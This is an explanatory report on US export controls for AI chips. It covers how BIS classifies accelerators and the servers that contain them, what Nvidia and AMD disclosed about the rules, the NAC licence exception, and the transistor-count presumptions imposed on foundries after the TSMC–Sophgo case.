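BIS may refuse a notification even for a chip whose specifications qualify, because it also considers the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. For that reason, it declined to publish a list of eligible chips. An approval covers only the exporter that filed the notification, so a competitor selling the same model must file its own. The association asked BIS to replace repeated notifications with a one-time review of the product and the end user, including an official classification. BIS did not adopt this proposal in April 2024, but it confirmed that one notification can cover several shipments of the same item to the same end user, up to the stated value and quantity.

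### What the companies told investors and BIS

Nvidia told investors on 17 October 2023, the day BIS released the new rule, that the rule would affect products including the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. A later filing added the L4. The rule was due to take effect a month later, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that it applied immediately to data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as affected by the earlier date. China had been providing about 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but the company did not expect a meaningful effect on its near-term results because demand elsewhere was strong.

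In August 2022 an AMD spokesman told Reuters that new licence requirements would stop exports of its MI250 to China, and that the company believed they did not affect the older MI100. The MI100's 16-bit peak of about 185 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of roughly 2,950, well below the 4,800 threshold that BIS adopted that October. Its die is about 750 mm², which gives a performance density of 3.9, so the 2023 test would put it in paragraph .b. After the 2023 rule, AMD named its MI250 and MI300 accelerators as restricted, along with some of its Versal chips, which are programmable devices of the kind the commenter had asked about.

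Intel's Gaudi 2, with a TPP of about 6,900, is in paragraph .a under the 2023 test however many Ethernet ports it has.

Statements like these give a classification but rarely show the calculation behind it or whether the company consulted BIS first. Official classifications are confidential unless the applicant publishes them, and a company can discuss a design with officials without requesting a classification.

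In December 2023 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was working closely with the US government to make sure its new chips for China complied with export rules. In May 2025, after the government had restricted the H20, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold it "with the approval of the previous administration". She did not explain what form the approval took. It could have been a formal classification, a reply to a notification or an informal assurance, and only a formal classification would have settled the chip's ECCN.

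Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that AMD had asked the Commerce Department about another chip, an accelerator it had weakened for the Chinese market. Before AMD had shipped any, officials told the company that the chip was still too powerful to sell in China without a licence.

### Designing to the limit

Nvidia defended the A800 in November 2022 by saying that it met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second claim mattered because the 2022 version of 3A090 also covered chips that users could program to reach 600 GB/s. If Nvidia had slowed the links with a setting that a customer could reverse, the entry would still have covered the A800.

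The 2022 version of entry 3A090 covered only chips with both a high processing score and a fast transfer rate. Nvidia's A800 had only the high score, so it was legally outside the entry. BIS responded with a 2023 rule that changed the entry from then on. In explaining the rule, BIS treated the problem as a gap in the controls and did not suggest that chips like the A800 had been covered all along.

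A designer's motive for choosing a lower speed does not affect a chip's classification under 3A090, provided that the chip really is slower. In April 2024, BIS wrote that an equipment maker that restructures its supply chain to avoid needing a licence would still need one. But that guidance concerned a control on the end use of goods, where the requirement depends on what the seller knows about their destination.

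A stronger objection is that the A800 and H800 undermined the rule's purpose. BIS introduced 3A090 to limit China's access to the computing power behind military AI and supercomputers, but the A800 could do as much arithmetic as the A100, and the H800 could do far more. BIS said in 2023 that it had learned that additional chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". That December, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that still let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day".

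The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, so a Chinese company would need more than six of them to match one H100 in theoretical processing, a serious handicap for training a large model. But Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full NVLink speed of 900 GB/s, which the 2023 test no longer measured, and faster memory, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a trained model is generating text. With the A800, Nvidia had instead kept the processing speed and reduced the link speed, as the earlier version of the test allowed.

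The industry's case rests partly on the revenue it would lose. The Semiconductor Industry Association put China's share of US chip sales in 2022 at 35% and argued that this revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. It also warned that controls on weaker chips would give Chinese makers a larger protected market and more reason to invest. The association represents companies that wanted to make these sales, so its forecast deserves some caution. But the Commerce Department did not want to end the trade either. Raimondo told Reuters, also in December 2023, that Nvidia could and should sell all but the most powerful AI chips to China, because most AI chips would have commercial uses. BIS had written this idea into its rule by creating the less restricted paragraph .b.

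If the government wants some sales to continue, companies will design products for the permitted range, and many will aim for the top of it because customers want speed. The H20's 1.3% margin does not by itself show that Nvidia defeated the rule. That depends on how useful a chip just below the limit is for the work BIS wanted to prevent. By that standard, the H800 largely defeated the purpose of the 2022 rule. The H20 was much more consistent with the aim of restricting training, but it exposed the lack of any limit on memory speed for processors.

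BIS could reduce this kind of redesign by replacing the numbers with a broad standard, such as any chip useful for advanced AI, but self-classification would become much less reliable because two careful engineers could classify the same chip differently. Fixed limits avoid most of that disagreement, although a small error can still change the classification of a chip close to a limit. If the H20's stated peak speed had been 2% too low, the chip would actually have belonged in paragraph .b.

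The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since used memory bandwidth as well as TPP, though not to classify chips. In January 2026 it introduced a case-by-case licence review that is open only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, according to its data sheet, so it is below the TPP limit by less than 1%. AMD announced the chip in 2024, before the limit existed.

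## How server makers classify machines that contain controlled chips

Many AI chips ship inside servers, and each server needs its own ECCN. A server containing even one chip that meets the limits in 3A090 is generally subject to the same licence requirements as the chip. Finding the right ECCN is harder, because a server is also a computer and usually an encryption product, and the control list has separate entries for each.

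### One chip or the whole machine

ECCN 4A090 applies to a computer, circuit board or other component if at least one chip inside it reaches the limits in 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the phrase "any of which", so the test applies to each chip separately. A server with one Nvidia H100 meets it, as does a server with eight. A circuit board that carries the chips is an electronic assembly, so it can meet the test before anyone installs it in a server.

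The older computer entry, 4A003, is based on the combined performance of a machine's processors. Paragraph .b covers digital computers with an "adjusted peak performance" (APP) above 70 weighted teraflops. To find the APP, the exporter multiplies each processor's peak speed on 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second, by a weighting factor (0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others), then adds up the results.

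Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's 64-bit speed as 34 trillion operations per second, or 67 trillion with its specialised matrix units. At the lower figure and with the 0.3 weighting, one H100 contributes 10.2 to the total and eight contribute 81.6. A server with one H100 is therefore well below the 4A003.b limit, and a server with eight is above it.

The table compares that machine with one built around eight H20s. The APP figures leave out the servers' ordinary processors, which add little.

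| | Eight H100s | Eight H20s |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of one chip | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Combined TPP | 126,656 | 18,944 |
| APP of the eight chips | 81.6 | About 2.4 |
| Meets 4A090? | Yes | No |
| Meets 4A003.b? | Yes | No |

The H20 server has a higher combined TPP than a single H100, but 4A090 does not cover it because no individual chip in it reaches the limits. The server's APP is very low because Nvidia gave the H20 very little 64-bit speed, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

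A limit on combined chip performance in 4A090 would catch the H20 server, but its reach would depend on what counts as one machine. A manufacturer could put four chips in each of two boxes and connect them with a cable. The single-chip test avoids that problem, and BIS relies on performance density to deal with buyers who combine many small chips.

### Why BIS created the .z paragraphs

When BIS introduced 4A090 in October 2022, many of the machines it meant to control already fell under another ECCN, so the rule extended the new licence requirements to any other item on the control list that reached the performance limits of 3A090 or 4A090. In BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), an exporter asked about a product with encryption that fell under 5A992.c but also met those limits. BIS replied that both sets of requirements applied and that the exporter could not use Licence Exception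 ENC, the usual exception for encryption products.

Under that arrangement, an exporter could correctly classify an AI server as 5A992.c, the same code as an ordinary office computer, so the code did not show that the server needed a licence for China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the general wording with .z paragraphs in nine ECCNs.

| ECCN | What the entry covers, in brief |
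|---|---|
| 3A001 | Certain electronic components |
| 4A003 | High-performance digital computers |
| 4A004 | Computers of unusual design, such as optical computers |
| 4A005 | Equipment for delivering or controlling intrusion software |
| 5A002 | Encryption hardware |
| 5A004 | Equipment for defeating or bypassing information security |
| 5A992 | Mass-market encryption hardware |
| 5D002 | Encryption software |
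| 5D992 | Mass-market encryption software |

Duffy, Slack and Coval add 4A090 to this list in *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, but BIS does not include it. A .z paragraph in 4A090 would serve little purpose, since everything in that entry already meets the limits.

A product in a .z paragraph is subject to the licence requirements of its original entry and those for advanced computing. BIS gives the example of 4A003.z, which covers machines that meet both 4A003.b and 4A090. The exporter needs a licence wherever 4A003.b requires one and for the advanced computing destinations. Outside Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, the exporter can use the same licence exceptions as for a 4A003.b computer. BIS corrected the entries in April 2024 to apply national security controls to the .z paragraphs, according to JD Supra, a legal publishing site.

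### Classifying a server with eight H100s

Suppose a company in Texas builds a rack server with eight H100s, two ordinary processors and a management controller that encrypts its connection to the administrator. The company could classify it as follows:

1. **Start with the accelerators.** The H100's TPP of 15,832 puts it in 3A090.a. The company does not need the die area, because a TPP of 4,800 or more is enough at any density.
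2. **Apply the single-chip test.** At least one chip meets 3A090.a, so the server meets 4A090.a.
3. **Check the other computer entries.** The server's APP is above 70, so it also meets 4A003.b. Without encryption, its code would be 4A003.z.
4. **Check the encryption.** Entry 5A002 covers computers that use strong encryption to keep data confidential, unless an exclusion applies. A product can move to 5A992.c if it qualifies as mass-market, which broadly means that the public can buy it from stock and install it without substantial help from the supplier. A desktop computer often qualifies. A server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and needs specialist installation has a weaker claim, so 5A002 is the more cautious choice.
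5. **Add the performance paragraph.** Because the server meets 4A090, its classification is 5A002.z. If it did qualify as mass-market, it would be 5A992.z.

The step from Category 4 to Category 5 is consistent with BIS's application rules, though it can look odd for a product that everyone calls a computer. If an application includes items controlled by both categories, the exporter must submit it under Category 5, according to the August 2026 text of CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748—Unique Application and Submission Requirements*.

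If the customer is in China, the company needs a licence. Its application must include a purchase order or equivalent contract, though the order can be conditional on BIS's approval. BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered. The August text also requires the company to report the combined TPP of each export item, which is 126,656 for each server. The company did not need this figure for the classification.

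In the export filing, the company enters 5A002 as the ECCN and begins the product description with ".z", because BIS told filers not to put the .z paragraph in the ECCN field. The company has to file for every destination, even if the shipment is worth less than $2,500.

The company also has to classify each configuration it sells. The same chassis without accelerators would be outside 4A090, and its ECCN would depend on its other parts. A product list with one ECCN for the whole model line would be wrong for some orders.

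Nvidia sells complete servers under the name DGX, as well as HGX boards that other companies build into their own machines. In October 2023, it told investors that the new rule's licence requirement covered any system containing one or more of the restricted chips, including DGX and HGX systems. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro sell servers built around the eight-H100 HGX board. The requirement Nvidia described therefore directly affected these servers too, although each company remains responsible for classifying the finished machine.

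### A server whose chips are below the limits

If the Texas company replaced the H100s with eight H20s, the machine would no longer meet 4A090 or 4A003.b. Without encryption, it would belong under 4A994.l, which covers computers containing chips at the lower 3A991.p level. With encryption, it would be 5A992.c if it qualified as mass-market and 5A002 if it didn't, and no .z paragraph would apply.

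This classification would not settle whether the company could ship the server to China. Even without a letter like the one Nvidia received in April 2025, a server maker would have needed a licence if it knew the machine was going into a supercomputer there.

Machines with gaming cards can be harder to classify. The note for chips not meant for data centres keeps Nvidia's RTX 4070 Ti out of 3A090, so a gaming computer with this card is outside 4A090. If a server maker puts the card in a rack server and advertises the server for data centres, it can argue that the chip's own design and marketing have not changed. But it is now marketing the chip, as part of the server, for the use that the note is meant to leave under control. Treating the server as controlled or asking BIS for a ruling would be safer.

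### What the server maker may not know

A missing die area is mostly a problem for data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800. The server maker may be unable to measure the area reliably, especially if the package holds several dies.

Server makers should ask the chipmaker for each part number's exact ECCN and paragraph, TPP and performance density. Being told that the chip is "export compliant" would not help, because that could mean only that the chipmaker had a licence or an exception for its own sale.

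Smaller companies may struggle even with good data. In comments on the 2022 rule, one commenter told BIS that only a few experts could fully understand it and that some exporters would respond by blocking lawful sales. Another put the number of affected products, software and technologies in the tens of millions. BIS disagreed that the rule was so complex, but it simplified the calculation for 3A090 and said it hoped to reduce the burden. A server maker still needs the chipmaker's figures to use the simpler formula.

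### Licence Exception Notified Advanced Computing

BIS partly addressed the missing data in the procedure for Licence Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). NAC authorises exports and re-exports to Macau, D:5 countries and companies based there, according to the November 2024 text of BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. It covers chips as well as machines in 4A090 and the .z paragraphs, but not data-centre products that meet the thresholds in 3A090.a.

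The eight-H100 server cannot use NAC. A desktop computer with an RTX 4090 can, because the card is in 3A090.a but the computer is for consumers. If a company put the same card in a rack server and marketed it to data centres, the server would probably be ineligible, because the data-centre exclusion applies to the item being exported, here the server.

Suppose a computer maker wants to sell 50 of the desktops to an architecture firm in Shanghai. According to Duffy and colleagues, it needs a written purchase order. It must also notify BIS through SNAP-R before shipping. The exporter selects "Export License Application" in SNAP-R and enters "NAC" in the special purpose field, according to BIS's *License exceptions*. Besides the performance figures and the evidence of design and marketing, the notification must give the exporter's contact details and the product's model and description. It must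 also name the purchaser, the consignees and the end user, and state the quantity, value and expected use.

BIS's offer to get a chip's performance density from its designer when a company doesn't have it helps only companies that already know their product may be controlled. A server maker that wrongly believes its chips are below the limits has no reason to file a notification, so BIS is unlikely to learn of the mistake and correct it.

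The procedure also suits direct sales better than sales through resellers. A notification can cover up to six items, though BIS recommends one model at a time. It can name only one ultimate consignee and one end user, and a distributor cannot be a party. The computer maker therefore cannot use a single notification to send stock to a Chinese wholesaler that has not yet found buyers.

On the 25th calendar day after BIS registers the notification, the online tracking system shows whether the exporter can use NAC, unless BIS has already contacted the exporter. A successful applicant receives a confirmation number beginning with "A" and enters it in the export filing with the licence code C67. Because the desktop uses encryption, the company must also meet the requirements of Licence Exception ENC. This was a change from October 2022, when BIS barred the use of ENC for such products.

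BIS refused to publish a list of eligible chips because its decision also depends on the details of each sale. That is a good reason not to promise approval, but it does not explain why BIS could not publish the TPP, density and ECCN paragraph of chips already on sale. Such a list would help server makers classify their machines without committing BIS to approve any sale.

### Servers under the November 2026 rule

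NAC is probably still available after the rule of 19 November 2026. BIS created it more than a year before the AI Diffusion Rule, which revised NAC and added three other exceptions, according to Hogan Lovells. Withdrawing the Diffusion Rule should therefore undo the revisions without abolishing NAC. CustomsMobile's *Part 740—License Exceptions* shows that section 740.8 was still in the regulations in March 2026. BIS does not mention NAC in its summary of the November rule. But the rule did amend part 740, so an exporter should check the current wording of section 740.8 before filing a notification.

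From November 2023 until the end of 2025, a temporary general licence let companies that assemble servers abroad send controlled chips to countries such as China for assembly, testing and distribution. The company receiving the chips could not have its headquarters or parent in a restricted country, and the finished products had to be for use outside those countries. BIS has kept a newer exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, although it has withdrawn most of the Diffusion Rule that contained it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

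The new control on remote access covers 4A090 and the .z paragraphs as well as the chips themselves. Each eight-H100 server has a TPP of 126,656, so 95 of them exceed the limit of 12 million for computing power supplied to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. Operators must count linked data centres together. A foreign server maker cannot avoid the control by arguing that US-origin chips make up only a small share of its machine's value, because BIS made the usual minimum-content rule inapplicable. The eight-H20 server is outside this control because neither the machine nor its chips fall under the listed entries.

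## Checking the chip designer's word: presumptions for foundries and laboratory tests

Server makers and the foundries that manufacture the chips both rely on chip designers for performance figures. In January 2025 BIS concluded that a designer could misstate its chip's performance, and therefore its ECCN, without the foundry finding out. Since then, a foundry has had to treat almost any processor made on a modern production line as 3A090.a unless it has evidence from a source that BIS accepts. In January 2026 BIS also began to ask for independent laboratory tests of some chips that companies want to sell to China.

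### What a foundry can check

A foundry works from a layout file, which describes the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. It knows the manufacturing process and the die size. It may not know how fast the finished chip will run or what else will go into the package, and a chip's total processing performance (TPP) depends on both.

BIS described the obstacles when it introduced the new rule. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's confidential design files, and even with permission, its engineers may struggle to work out performance from a layout. Another company often does the packaging. A die with a TPP of 1,500 is below every limit in 3A090, but if the designer has four of these dies packaged as one chip, the chip has a TPP of 6,000, above the 4,800 threshold. The foundry could therefore have an accurate description of each die and still be helping to make a controlled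 chip.

BIS wrote that the risk of a designer misstating an ECCN "is not hypothetical" and cited Chinese buyers' use of intermediaries and shell companies. It did not name a case, but one was already public.

### The dies in Huawei's processor

In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest foundry. US rules restrict sales to Huawei. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo had ordered a matching die from TSMC, which then suspended shipments to Sophgo. Verdict reports that the US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025.

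How the design reached TSMC is less certain. According to TechSpot, two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei could no longer work with TSMC because of sanctions, so it gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them on. The quantity is also uncertain. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip* puts it at nearly three million chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up* estimates that there was enough silicon for about a million processors with two dies each, or roughly two million dies.

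In April 2025, a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2025) said that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle a Commerce Department investigation. The rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so such a penalty would imply sales of at least $500 million. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) reported that it was unclear how or when the matter would end. Neither TSMC nor the department appears to have announced a settlement or penalty since.

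If TSMC had known that the dies were for Huawei, the restrictions on Huawei should have stopped the sale whatever the ECCN. A correct classification could have been a second safeguard, because a chip in 3A090 needs a licence for China even if the buyer is not on a blacklist. The case shows that a foundry can supply a prohibited customer, apparently without meaning to. It does not establish that Sophgo misstated an ECCN, because neither company appears to have published the specifications that Sophgo gave TSMC.

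### The warning sign of 2023

BIS had tried to help foundries spot such orders in October 2023, when it added a "red flag" (a warning sign to investigate before shipping) to the EAR. The red flag applied to any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. If the foundry could not resolve its doubts, it was supposed to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

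The red flag missed some controlled chips. Nvidia's L4, which falls under 3A090.a because of its high performance density, has 35.8 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. A foundry that received an order for a similar chip from an unknown designer would have seen no red flag. BIS acknowledged in 2025 that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the 3A090 limits, and that the red flag gave foundries no guidance on them. A designer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company combine it with other dies.

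BIS therefore looked for facts that a manufacturer could establish without trusting the designer. It chose the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package, which the foundry and the packaging company can work out together.

### The presumption of January 2025

The new rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It covers logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometre node" or below, or with non-planar transistors. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and a lower number usually means smaller transistors. The 16/14 generation is about a decade old, so the rule covers many chips for phones, televisions and cars as well as AI processors.

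When a foundry wants to export such a chip, it must presume that the chip is in 3A090.a and that its designer made or marketed it for data centres. The second presumption prevents the foundry from using the exclusion for less powerful consumer chips. Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) companies, which package and test chips for others, must presume the same.

The presumption does not apply to anyone else. A designer that receives its finished chips and sells them abroad classifies them in the usual way, as does a server maker. The same chip can therefore be classified as 3A090.a when the foundry ships it and 3A991.p when the designer does.

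A foundry or OSAT company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. **The designer's figures.** A designer that BIS has "approved", or that qualifies as "authorized", provides a data sheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, showing that it is outside 3A090.a.
2. **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and attests that the transistor count is below the limit.
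3. **Packaging by an approved OSAT company.** A company on BIS's list packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

BIS's first list of approved OSAT companies included 24 companies, one of which was TSMC. BIS was evidently willing to trust TSMC's own transistor counts, even though it did not want foundries to rely on what unvetted customers told them.

The transistor limit depends on the year of export and on whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory.

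| Year of export | With high-bandwidth memory | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion, read literally |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The odd figure for 2028 comes from the January 2025 rule, which sets the 35 billion limit for exports "completed in 2027" and the next limit for exports in 2029 or later. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to cover 2028 as well, but a careful foundry would ask BIS before relying on that.

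Another passage has a more serious mistake. In explaining the rule, BIS wrote that a chip is presumed to be 3A090.a if its package exceeds the transistor limit and no approved designer has vouched for it. The corresponding paragraph of the regulation refers to packages "below" the limit, which would reverse the test. BIS reissued the whole entry in February 2025 to correct its licence requirements, but did not fix this wording or the gap for 2028.

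### Counting the transistors

The count includes every covered logic die in the package. The simplest method is to multiply the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. Designers rarely pack the whole die that tightly, so the result may be well above the true number, and a chip that is below the limit by this method is safely below it. For a closer case, the manufacturer can use standard design software to estimate the number from the layout file.

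The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors from its transistor count. Designers add these transistors, which do no computing, to keep the surface even during manufacturing. BIS's method for layout files counts "both active and passive" transistors, which may well include dummy ones.

If a designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs the OSAT company's statement about the final package before it can ship the die to that company. The association also pointed out that the package does not exist yet at that stage, so the OSAT company can only describe the planned design, using technical details from the foundry.

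Even an accurate transistor count does not prove that a chip is outside 3A090.a. If a designer shrank the L4 proportionally to 29.9 billion transistors, its TPP would fall from about 1,940 to about 1,620 and its performance density would stay the same. The chip would still be in 3A090.a, which starts at a TPP of 1,600 for chips with that performance density, but the foundry could overcome the presumption. From 2029, the foundry could also overcome it for a chip with as many transistors as the full-size L4. BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limit is an advanced AI processor, which is probably true of most orders. But a determined buyer could design a chip that stays below the limit and is still in 3A090.a.

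Overcoming the presumption does not change a chip's actual classification. A foundry that knows its customer's chip meets the 3A090.a limits cannot ignore that just because the transistor count is low enough to overcome the presumption.

### Approved and authorized designers

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Boeing. BIS and other agencies chose them after considering factors such as ownership, history of buying advanced chips and compliance with export controls. A foundry can rely on these designers' figures without counting transistors. Self-classification continues much as before for these companies, although BIS can suspend or remove a listing.

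A designer that wants to join the list emails BIS a request in the form of an advisory opinion. The designer must describe its ownership and any links to governments or armed forces, list the advanced chips it expects to design with their ECCNs and performance, and agree to inspections by US officials. A company is ineligible if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A refusal does not create a new licence requirement or prevent the company from applying again.

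"Authorized" was a temporary status for companies that BIS had not yet vetted. Until 13 April 2026, it covered designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which consist mostly of US allies and partners. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent could be located in Macau or a D:5 country, and the designer had to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Under the January 2025 text, a designer seeking this status after 13 April 2026 must also have applied for approval, and the status ends 180 days after the application. A company that applied on 1 December 2026 would lose it on 30 May 2027, even if BIS had not yet decided.

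Foundries report to BIS every quarter on the chips they make for authorized designers if those chips are in 3A090.a or presumed to be. Each report identifies the designer, the products and the quantity sold, and includes a 21-question form about the customer. The questions include whether the company lacks a website, shares an address with a military site, shares senior staff with a blacklisted company or is paying more than the market price. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag. Once BIS approves a designer, the foundry no longer has to report on it.

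This system is better suited to finding shell companies than to checking a chip's performance. An authorized designer with a real office and a normal order could still supply a false TPP, and nothing on the form would show that it was false. But BIS would have a record of who ordered the chips and how many they ordered, which would make a later investigation easier.

### An honest designer's chip

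Suppose a small Singapore company designs a processor for security cameras, and a foundry in Taiwan makes it on a 7-nanometre process. The die measures 80 mm² and performs 40 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 320, a fifth of the lowest TPP threshold in 3A090. The chip has no encryption, and its correct ECCN is 3A991.p.

Under the January 2025 rule, the foundry would have dealt with the chip as follows:

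1. **Apply the presumption.** The process is more advanced than the 16/14 node, so the foundry had to start by treating the chip as 3A090.a.
2. **Check the designer's status.** The company was not on the approved list. It could not be authorized either, because Singapore is outside Country Groups A:1 and A:5. The foundry could not rely on its data sheet, even though the figures were correct.
3. **Count the transistors.** If the process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, the highest possible count is 7.2 billion, far below 30 billion.
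4. **Arrange the packaging.** The foundry could package the chip in Taiwan and attest to the count itself, or send it to an approved OSAT company such as ASE. A cheaper local packaging company that was not on the list would not do.

The foundry could then ship the finished chips to Singapore as 3A991.p without a licence, assuming there was no problem with the buyer or the use. The company would have fewer packaging suppliers to choose from and some extra paperwork, but it would not have to wait for a BIS decision.

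If the foundry could not overcome the presumption, the January 2025 rule required a licence for every destination. BIS's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule raised doubts about that requirement. In August 2026 a House member was still urging the government to enforce the due diligence rule for chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

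### The amendment of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS kept the presumption but made it harder to overcome for designers in certain places. BIS said the change reduces the number of "pathways" for designers located in destinations where advanced chips require a licence, and would give the government oversight of companies from those places that use advanced factories in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

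A transistor count from the foundry or an approved OSAT company can no longer overcome the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the destinations that now need a licence for 3A090.a chips. Only the designer's own figures can, and only if the designer is approved or authorized. The details are in 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews.

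Together with the eligibility rules of January 2025, the amendment has these effects:

| Where the designer and its ultimate parent are based | Can the foundry rely on the designer's figures? | Can it rely on a transistor count? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, or an A:1 or A:5 country such as the Netherlands | Yes, if the designer is approved or authorized | Yes |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil, or a D:1 or D:4 country outside D:5 | Yes, if BIS has approved the designer | No |
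| China, another D:5 country or Macau | No | No |

A designer in the Netherlands with a Chinese parent belongs in the bottom row.

Until BIS approves the Singapore camera company, the foundry now has to treat the company's chip as 3A090.a regardless of the 7.2 billion count, and needs a licence to send it to Singapore. The foundry may still be able to ship the chips directly to a camera factory in Germany without a licence, because the same rule ended the worldwide licence requirement and Germany is not on the list of restricted destinations. The company might change its delivery arrangements while it waits.

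BIS's 2025 version of the note to 3A090.a did not list an official classification as a way to overcome the presumption. It would be strange for BIS to presume that its own ruling was wrong, and a company facing the presumption could reasonably request a classification. But before shipping, a foundry should get BIS to confirm in writing that it can rely on the ruling.

A Chinese designer cannot become approved or authorized, so its foundry would need a licence even for a television chip. Under BIS's January 2026 review policy, an application to send a 3A090.a chip from Taiwan to China faces a presumption of denial, because case-by-case review is only for exports from the United States.

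TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers within days of the rule, according to Morales (2026), who describes a threat to the supply of smartphone, television and car chips. In South Korea, 이 reports concern about Samsung's foundry business and the country's packaging companies. Six of the 24 approved OSAT companies are Korean. The designers that had used the transistor-count exemptions were mainly small and medium-sized companies without approved status. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

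According to the Korean article, the amendment is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia to order AI chips that stay below the transistor limit. The shrunken L4 suggests such a scheme is technically possible, so the concern is reasonable. But the amendment treats a chip with 7 billion transistors, which is far below the limit, the same way as one with 29 billion.

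### Laboratory tests for exports to China

Testing a finished chip is a more direct way to check its designer's figures. BIS introduced such tests in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. They are one of the conditions for case-by-case review of applications to send chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as Nvidia's H200, to China or Macau.

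The applicant must give BIS the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, and explain any change to the specifications since the model first went on sale, which should help officials notice an altered version. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm the technical capabilities described in the application.

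The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It also cannot be controlled by a company from Macau or a D:5 country. It can test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip, but the laboratory chooses the sample, so the exporter cannot submit only its slowest chips.

Sampling should catch a false specification that covers a whole model, since almost any chip in the batch would reveal it. It is less reliable if someone mixes in a few faster chips. If 1% of a large batch were faster than declared and the laboratory tested 50 chips at random, it would miss all the faster ones about 60% of the time.

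TPP is also hard to test because it is a theoretical peak that chips normally fall short of when running real software. A laboratory that only timed a program would probably report too low a figure. To confirm the TPP, it would also have to determine how many processing units are active and how fast they can run.

These tests verify the specifications in a licence application, but the exporter still has to classify the chip before applying. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, nearly 16,000, so it is in 3A090.a and needs a licence for China. A successful test confirms that the chip is below the ceiling for case-by-case review, but BIS can still refuse the licence.

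The same tests could not easily replace the presumption for foundries either. A foundry often has to send bare dies to another company for packaging before there is a finished chip to test. In a case like Sophgo's, a laboratory could have examined the finished processor only after TSMC had handed over the dies. Testing the first packaged samples before mass production might be more useful, but a dishonest designer could have a small batch packaged one way for the laboratory and the rest another way for its real customer.

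### The cost to small designers

BIS expected the January 2025 rule to lead to 375 more licence applications a year, along with 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. The estimate covers paperwork but not the larger costs of a delayed product or of a designer losing access to a packaging company.

Large companies can absorb these costs more easily, and many were on the approved list from the start. A new company with one product has to make its case to a committee of government agencies that will consider its compliance history, which may be very short. A foundry with limited capacity may also prefer customers that need no extra checks.

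Prototypes are a particular problem. Small designers often split the cost of a "multi-project wafer", on which a foundry makes a few hundred dies of each design. Those few hundred dies would be of little use to anyone building a large AI system. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt these wafers, or at least to let the foundry attest to the transistor count without an approved OSAT company. If BIS wanted a limit, the association suggested 600 bare dies or ten wafers per production run for each end user.

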